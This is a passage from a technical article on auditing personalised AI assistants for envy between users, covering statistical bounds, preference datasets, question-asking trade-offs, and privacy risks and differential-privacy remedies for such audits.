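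They prove that no other rule avoids this problem in general. In their proof, each person is described by q numbers between 0 and 1. The space of possible people is divided into 4^q cubes with one person at the centre of each, and a coin toss decides which of two outcomes each person prefers. The developer sees half of these people and gives them their favourites, but learns nothing from them about anyone else's tastes. Whatever rule the developer uses, one of the outcomes goes to at least half of the people outside the sample, and about half of those who receive it would have preferred the other. If q is large, then almost certainly the first person substantially envies the second in at least 4% of ordered pairs. When q is 10, this happens even with a sample of 524,288 people, and when q is 20, even with about 550 billion.

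The exponential requirement disappears if the developer chooses from a simple family of rules. Balcan and colleagues measure simplicity by the Natarajan dimension d. This is the size of the largest group of people for whom we can name two different outcomes per person such that, however we pick one of the two for each person, some rule in the family makes exactly those picks. If each rule picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of q features, d is at most q.

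Their theorem covers systems that choose at random among m such rules with fixed probabilities. If the system passes with limits α and β on enough sampled pairs, it also passes on the whole population with limits α + 7κ and β + 4κ, where κ sets the precision. The test needs on the order of d·m²/κ² pairs, times a logarithm, so the number grows almost in proportion to d. With κ = 0.01, a limit of 10% of pairs becomes 17%, and a limit of 0.05 on the gap becomes 0.09. The theorem assumes that the developer knows the sampled users' preferences exactly.

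Some personalised systems are simple enough for this result to be useful. Suppose a system describes each user by 20 numbers and each response by 32 head scores, and ranks a fixed set of responses by a weighted sum of every product of a user number and a head score. There are 20 × 32 = 640 products, so d is at most 640. A language model that generates text with billions of adjustable parameters presumably has a much larger dimension, so testing new users directly is more practical than relying on the theorem.

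### What existing datasets contain

A developer who uses published preference data may still need to collect new judgements. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 scored responses from 1,500 people and links every score to the person who gave it. But participants wrote their own prompts and scored only the responses to those, so no two people judged the same response.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose from the same set of responses. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is the first dataset of general preferences with this overlap, although the earlier DICES dataset had several people judge the safety of the same conversations.

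In *PersonalLLM* (2024), the simulated users built from ten reward models can score every response, which gives a complete evaluation table for any prompt.

| Dataset | Judges per prompt | Median comparisons per person | Real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1 | 19 | yes |
| Community Alignment | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 67 | yes |
| PersonalLLM | every simulated user | no limit | no |

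None of these datasets records a person's judgement of an answer that a personalised system wrote for someone else. Community Alignment comes closest, because an auditor could pretend that the system had given each of the ten people one of the four responses. Someone who chose response A but received B envies whoever received A. But each person picked only a favourite, so the data don't show whether that person would also prefer C to B.

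The dataset also tests a user-conditioned reward model on answers that express different values. Zhang and colleagues found that language models usually offer responses with similar values, which gives people little to disagree about. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four ordinary responses contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. A dataset without such differences can't show whether a model would recognise that one user prefers the answer given to another.

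PersonalLLM is useful for checking that an audit algorithm works, but its users can be less varied than they seem. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues drew each user's weights from a distribution with a concentration parameter of 0.001, which is so small that nearly all of a user's weight almost always falls on one of the ten reward models. Their 100 users therefore have only about ten different tastes, and nearly every user has the same row of the table as someone else.

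### Asking before the system answers

The time users spend judging other people's answers could instead go into telling the system what they want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this choice. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about an answer. The system asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

U = n − k − B,

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question costs the user as much as one wrong guess. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, apart from some random individual variation.

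Suppose there is no individual variation, 90% of users belong to one group, and n is 6. Without questions, the system guesses that everyone belongs to the majority. The majority get a utility of 6 and the minority get 0, for an average of 5.4. Asking each user one question would reveal their group and give everyone 5. A system that maximises average utility therefore asks nothing, and the minority never get what they want. When n is above 10, asking raises the average, because a wrong guess then loses more utility.

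If the system asks nobody, all users receive the same answer, and if it asks everybody, all receive their favourite, so there is no envy to detect in either case. Envy appears when the system asks only some users. For example, if it asks only subscribers, a minority user on the free tier gets 0 but would get 5 under the subscribers' policy, even after the deduction for being asked.

Putting more weight on the worst-off users can change how many questions are worth asking. Park, Donahue and Raghavan used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and treated each person's top two as the kinds they like. When each question lowered a user's utility by 0.3, asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As the researchers increased the weight on low utilities, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, which means asking about every kind. In their theoretical model, where each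 question lowered utility by more, the best number could fall again at high weights because the questions used up everyone's utility.

People seem to prefer being asked about their tastes over having them inferred. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74.2 out of 100 on average when it was based on explicit judgements or stated preferences, and at 52.5 when preferences were inferred from sources such as chat history or demographics. If the system then learns from users' answers, an auditor needs fresh judgements for the envy check, because a system can fit the ones it has already seen.

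## What an envy check exposes about users

Checking for envy by asking users for new judgements means showing some of them answers that the system would have written for others. Using a reward model avoids this, but the operator then needs a profile of each user from which the model can predict their tastes. With either method, the published result can reveal something about the users whose judgements were collected or predicted, and about the users whose answers were judged.

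### Reading answers written for someone else

Do and colleagues tell auditors to check that using other people's recommendation policies creates no privacy problems, then assume it doesn't. Their recommender picks songs or films from a common catalogue, so a single item reveals little about the person the system chose it for, but a chatbot's answer can reveal much more.

A policy swap on Ana's own prompts doesn't show her Ben's prompts. But if Ben's policy includes the system's memory of earlier conversations, its answer to her tax question might mention that he still owes money on a bakery he sold last year. No published source seems to discuss this risk for envy checks, but it follows from how assistants use stored facts. If one answer in a hundred contained such a fact, a comparison with 738 choices would show Ana about seven such answers. If she knew the policy belonged to a colleague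 or a relative, even a vague remark might identify him.

The swap can also leak information in the other direction. If the system stores Ana's tax question in Ben's memory, it may later mention her business to him. The auditor can prevent this by running a copy of Ben's policy that can't write to his memory.

Hiding Ben's facts from Ana is harder, because the available remedies change what the check measures. An auditor could replace users' own prompts with a public set, generate all the answers in advance and discard any that contain personal facts. But envy depends on what users ask. In the earlier example, three-quarters of Ana's prompts are quick questions and the rest are about tax, and she prefers her own policy to Ben's by 2.5 points. If the public set had the opposite proportions, her own policy would be worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 to her, and Ben's would be worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75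 × 9 = 7.5. The check would show an envy gap of 2.5 points, although she doesn't envy Ben on the prompts she sends.

The auditor could instead give the system an invented profile, such as a fictional business owner with twenty years' experience. This tests how the system treats that kind of person, which may differ from how it treats Ben. If Ben gets better answers because the operator has marked his account as important, the invented profile won't reproduce the difference unless the auditor knows about the mark and copies it. A profile also reveals more about Ben the more closely it matches his.

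A policy based on what a whole group of users has in common reveals less about individuals, but it also hides individual advantages. Suppose Ana would rate Ben's answers 5 points above her own and those of the nine other people in his group equal to her own. Her average gap towards the group is only 0.5 points, which may fall within the tolerance. The policy must also use a group profile, because if the auditor picked a random member's policy each time, the answers could still repeat that member's facts.

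A user-conditioned reward model avoids these compromises, because Ana doesn't have to read Ben's answers at all.

### What a profile gives away

A model that can predict whether Ana would prefer Ben's answer can also predict whether she would prefer an answer with a particular political or religious slant. Anyone who can run the model with her profile can write two answers with different slants and compare their scores. An operator can restrict who does this but can't remove the ability from the model, because an envy check needs predictions about answers Ana has never judged.

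Storing the profile as numbers instead of readable text offers limited protection. *RAID* (2025), a defence for recommender systems, assumes an attacker who has users' embeddings and knows a sensitive attribute, such as gender, for some of those users. The attacker trains a classifier on them and applies it to the rest. *RAID* also lists recommendations as a source for such inferences, so Ben's answers could reveal his attributes to Ana even if they repeated no facts about him.

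The choices that users contributed to training can leak too. A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed one for preference data. It needs the trained language model π and a reference model π_0, such as the same model before preference training. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the attacker computes

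π(y⁺ | x)/π_0(y⁺ | x) − π(y⁻ | x)/π_0(y⁻ | x).

A large value suggests that the pair was in the training data. Feng and colleagues measured success by how often the attack ranks a random training pair above a random pair from outside the training data. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, an open language model.

| Training method | Stack Exchange questions | IMDB film reviews |
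|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 93% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model | 52% | 51% |

Feng and colleagues think the film reviews leaked less because the task was so easy that the model generalised instead of memorising. On the Stack Exchange data, the model trained with a separate reward model was harder to attack and better at the task, with an average reward of −0.77 compared with −1.04.

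In an envy check with Li and colleagues' P-RLHF, an auditor uses the personalised model to compute the score τ log[π(y | x, i)/π_0(y | x)], which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio used in the attack. An auditor who can compute these scores can therefore probably test whether a user made a particular choice, though nobody seems to have tried this on a personalised model. Feng and colleagues attacked only the finished language models. A separate reward model learns from the pairs directly, so someone with access to it might do better than 52%.

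### Keeping choices on users' devices

In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on that user's data and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a shared reward model, which each device then fine-tuned on its own user's choices. They tested the approach on data from 34 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts.

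| Accuracy after local fine-tuning | Qwen2-0.5B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 54.6% | 67.7% |
| Shared model trained on pooled data | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| Shared model trained by ordinary federated averaging | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| Shared model trained by FedGD, the new method | 64.4% | 72.4% |

Keeping the data on the devices improved accuracy here. Some of the differences are small, since each person had only 50 test comparisons. With the smaller model, FedGD got 24 more of the 1,700 comparisons right than ordinary averaging did, in a single training run.

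Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging, which keeps what users' copies of the model have in common. Users with opposite tastes change their copies in opposite directions on which response is better, and these changes cancel. The users agree on what distinguishes the responses, so the averaged model keeps that information. It scores the two responses almost equally, and a little local training can teach it to prefer either one. In a test with 40 simulated users in four equal groups, its accuracy rose from 50.4% to 93.5% after ten local training steps, while the accuracy of a model trained on pooled data rose only from 50.5% to 52.2%.

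The cancellation fails if some groups are larger than others. When 30 of the 40 users preferred elementary explanations and ten preferred PhD-level ones, accuracy with ten local steps was 61.8%. Drawing users evenly from the groups raised it to 92.4%, although ordinary averaging also reached 90.6% accuracy when training ran twice as long.

FedGD sorts users into groups with similar tastes, then draws users evenly across the groups. On the simulated data, it recovered all four groups exactly. The server can therefore learn which level of explanation each user prefers, and whether they like humour, without seeing any of their choices. This grouping protects users with rare tastes from inaccurate models, but it also lets the server identify them.

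*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a federated version of variational preference learning that shares even more. Each device keeps its user's choices but sends the server a profile made up of the mean and variance of the user's latent variable, 32 numbers each. The server passes these profiles to other users' devices, which often have too little data of their own. With 100 simulated users and Gemma-2B, GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a fixed baseline in 60% of helpfulness comparisons, against 43% for a federated method with one reward model for everyone. The method also separated users who value helpfulness from those who value harmlessness much more clearly than a plain federated version did. That separation makes the profiles more useful for an envy check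 and more revealing to anyone who obtains them.

If the personalised model stays on Ana's device, the auditor can send Ben's answer there and have the device return only whether she envies him. Her device has to process the answer even if she never reads it. Sending an embedding instead of the text may not hide much. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) examines whether someone can identify items in a recommender system from their language-model embeddings alone, and finds that leaks of this kind can spread to users.

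### Training with differential privacy

Updated parameters can also reveal preferences, so *Beyond Centralization* (2026), which describes a federated recommender, adds random noise to them before the server combines them. The amount of noise comes from differential privacy, a standard that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006. A randomised algorithm M meets it with privacy budget η if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit and any set E of possible outputs,

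P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^η · P(M(D′) ∈ E).

Changing one unit can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely when η = 1, 7.4 times when η = 2, and almost 3,000 times when η = 8. *Beyond Centralization* uses η = 2. Many training methods also allow a small probability that the limit fails. Any later calculation that uses only the private output needs no further noise.

What differential privacy protects depends on the unit of data it covers. If the unit is a single choice, a device can use randomised response, which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies to preference data. The device reports the user's true choice with probability e^η/(1 + e^η), or 73% when η = 1, and the opposite choice otherwise. This obscures which answer Ana preferred but not what she asked.

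In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) argue that the user's question may be the sensitive part of a preference record. In their example, a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area asks about medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease, and these details could identify the person without a name. They therefore protect the whole record: the prompt, both responses and the choice. They add noise only while training the reward model, then use that model to pick the best of several answers from a public language model, which causes no further privacy loss.

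Cho and Sun's reward model, trained on 32,000 comparisons, agreed with 58.9% of held-out human choices at η = 0.5, 59.4% at η = 1 and 59.7% at η = 2. Quadrupling η, which reduces the noise, raised agreement by only 0.8 percentage points. Cho and Sun suggest that agreement is limited because they trained only the last layer on top of fixed features, which less noise can't overcome. Methods that added noise while training the language model itself reached only 52% to 53%.

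Private training of a language model can work better with a larger privacy budget. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), private training improved accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 and 3.6 percentage points at η = 8. But the rewards in that training depend on whether an answer is correct, which is the same for every user.

#### Protecting everything a user contributed

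Cho and Sun's guarantee covers one record, but a user-conditioned model needs many records from each person. When several records change, their budgets add up. With η = 1 per record, someone who supplied 30 choices has a combined budget of 30, which allows a factor of about 10 trillion. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore treats all of one user's records as a single unit.

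This stronger protection conflicts with the purpose of a profile. Suppose half of all users prefer S to L, and someone who knows nothing else about Ana sees a profile fitted to her choices with user-level budget η. By definition, this person can correctly guess which answer she prefers with probability at most e^η/(1 + e^η). This limit restricts an auditor as much as an attacker, though no published source seems to apply it to envy checks.

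| Accuracy needed for such a prediction | Smallest possible budget η |
|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 91% | 2.3 |
| 99.5% | 5.3 |

The 99.5% in the last row is the accuracy that kept false flags at 5% in the earlier example with ten comparisons per user. Reaching that accuracy on a preference that splits users evenly requires a privacy budget large enough for Ana's data to make some outputs about 200 times as likely.

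User-level privacy thus suits the parts of a reward model that everyone shares, such as the heads, better, because each person has little influence there. Each user's weights can stay on their own device without noise. Cho and Sun's results give some idea of how much this protection would degrade the shared part, but they trained a single reward model for everyone, and protecting whole users requires more noise than protecting single records.

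### Publishing the result

Suppose Ana has S and Ben has L, and the operator announces that one of its two users is envious. Ben knows that he isn't, so he can infer that Ana prefers L. In a larger service, someone who compared the check's exact results before and after Ana joined could still learn something about her.

The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to protect a published number. It adds noise z with a probability density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where the scale b is the number's sensitivity divided by η. Sensitivity is the most that one user's data can change the number.

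No published source seems to derive the sensitivity of an envy measure, but the derivation is short. Assume that the reward model and all other users' policies are fixed. If Ana's data change, her evaluations may change, which affects the n − 1 pairs in which she judges someone else's response. Her own response may change as well, which affects the n − 1 pairs in which others judge hers. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs in total, so the share with envy changes by at most

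2(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)] = 2/n.

With 1,000 users and η = 1, the noise has a scale of 0.2 percentage points and stays within 0.6 points 95% of the time. An operator could publish a figure such as 7.4% with little loss of accuracy. Budgets add up across repeated reports, so twelve monthly reports with a total budget of 1 would each need noise with a scale of 2.4 points.

The number of envious users is much harder to publish. If Ana's response stays the same, her data can change only whether she is envious, so the count changes by at most 1. But her data may also change what she receives. If nobody is envious and the system then gives her an answer that everyone else would prefer to their own, the count jumps from 0 to n − 1, or to n if she becomes envious too. For a service with 1,000 users, the noise would then need a scale of 1,000 users. Do and colleagues' measure of average envy has the same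 problem, because one very attractive response can raise everybody's largest gap.

An exact certificate of no envy is also hard to publish while protecting privacy, since one user can decide whether the system passes. If the certificate must be equally accurate for systems that pass and systems that fail, it can be right with probability at most 73% at η = 1. Balcan and colleagues' condition, which limits the share of pairs with envy, is easier to certify privately because one user rarely decides the outcome.

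An auditor can also test a sample of pairs. If the sample has 600 pairs and no user appears in more than one, each user can change the share by at most 1/600. At η = 1, the noise then has a scale of 0.17 percentage points, which is small compared with the sampling error.

The Laplace mechanism requires users to trust whoever calculates the exact figure. If they don't, each device could compare its user's response with one other person's and report the result using randomised response. If the true share were 7.4%, an estimate from 1,000 devices at η = 1 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with 1.6 without the added noise. The privacy guarantee would cover only the reported judgement, not Ben's answer, which Ana's device would still have to receive to make the comparison.

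#### When the users' data trained the models

The sensitivity of 2/n holds only if the reward model and everyone else's policies are fixed. Operators often train both on data from the users they audit. Ana's choices then affect the shared parameters and, through them, every entry in the evaluation table. If many users are close to indifferent between S and L, a slight change in the scores could create or remove envy in thousands of pairs. Without further assumptions, one user could change the share by as much as 100 percentage points.

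The simplest solution is to train the shared parts on one set of people and audit a different set. Variational preference learning makes this practical because it needs no retraining for new users. If each audited user's choices affect only that user's profile and policy, the limit of 2/n holds again.

Alternatively, the operator can train the shared parts with user-level differential privacy and then add noise to the result. A privacy budget of 1 for training and 1 for publication gives each user a total of 2. This covers the shared reward model, the shared part of the policies and the published figure, but not the profiles, which the operator must still keep secret.

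### Private fair division

An allocation can reveal people's preferences even if nobody publishes whether it is envy-free. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022), in *Differentially Private Fair Division*, study this for m indivisible items and n people, where everyone can see who received what. Because envy may be unavoidable with indivisible items, they allow envy that would disappear after removing at most c items from the envied person's bundle, and ask how large c must be to protect privacy. The answer depends on how much of a person's data may change.

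With n people and m items, the algorithm needs a c of order at most n log m if only one person's valuation of one item may change. If a person's whole utility function may change, no algorithm can guarantee a c below the order of √((m/n) log n) when there are many items per person. For a fixed number of people, going from 10,000 to a million items increases the first bound by 50% and the second tenfold.

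The second limit is high because the allocation can depend only slightly on any one person's preferences, which leaves much to chance. Suppose each of ten people receives 1,000 items and likes any given item with probability one half. Each person likes 500 items in a bundle on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. On average, the best of the other nine bundles has about 23 more items that the person likes than their own.

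In *Differentially Private Multicolor Discrepancy and Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, Dupré la Tour (2026) widens the gap between the two cases. When one valuation may change and values add up across items, a c of the order of √n + log³ m is enough, though the algorithm may take exponential time. When a whole utility function may change, a fixed or random allocation that ignores preferences already achieves the best possible order. Protecting a person's entire utility function therefore makes it almost unusable for allocation, much as user-level privacy limits what a published profile can predict.

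The conflict is different for AI responses that the system can copy freely. Giving everyone the same answer creates no envy and reveals nobody's tastes, but users lose the benefit of personalisation. The answers also needn't be public. Dupré la Tour describes a weaker standard, joint differential privacy, which lets Ana's allocation depend on her own preferences but limits what everyone else's allocations together reveal about them. An assistant can meet this standard if it combines a privately trained shared model with each user's own profile, because Ana's profile then affects only her own answers. A policy swap breaks this separation whenever it shows Ben an answer based on Ana's profile.
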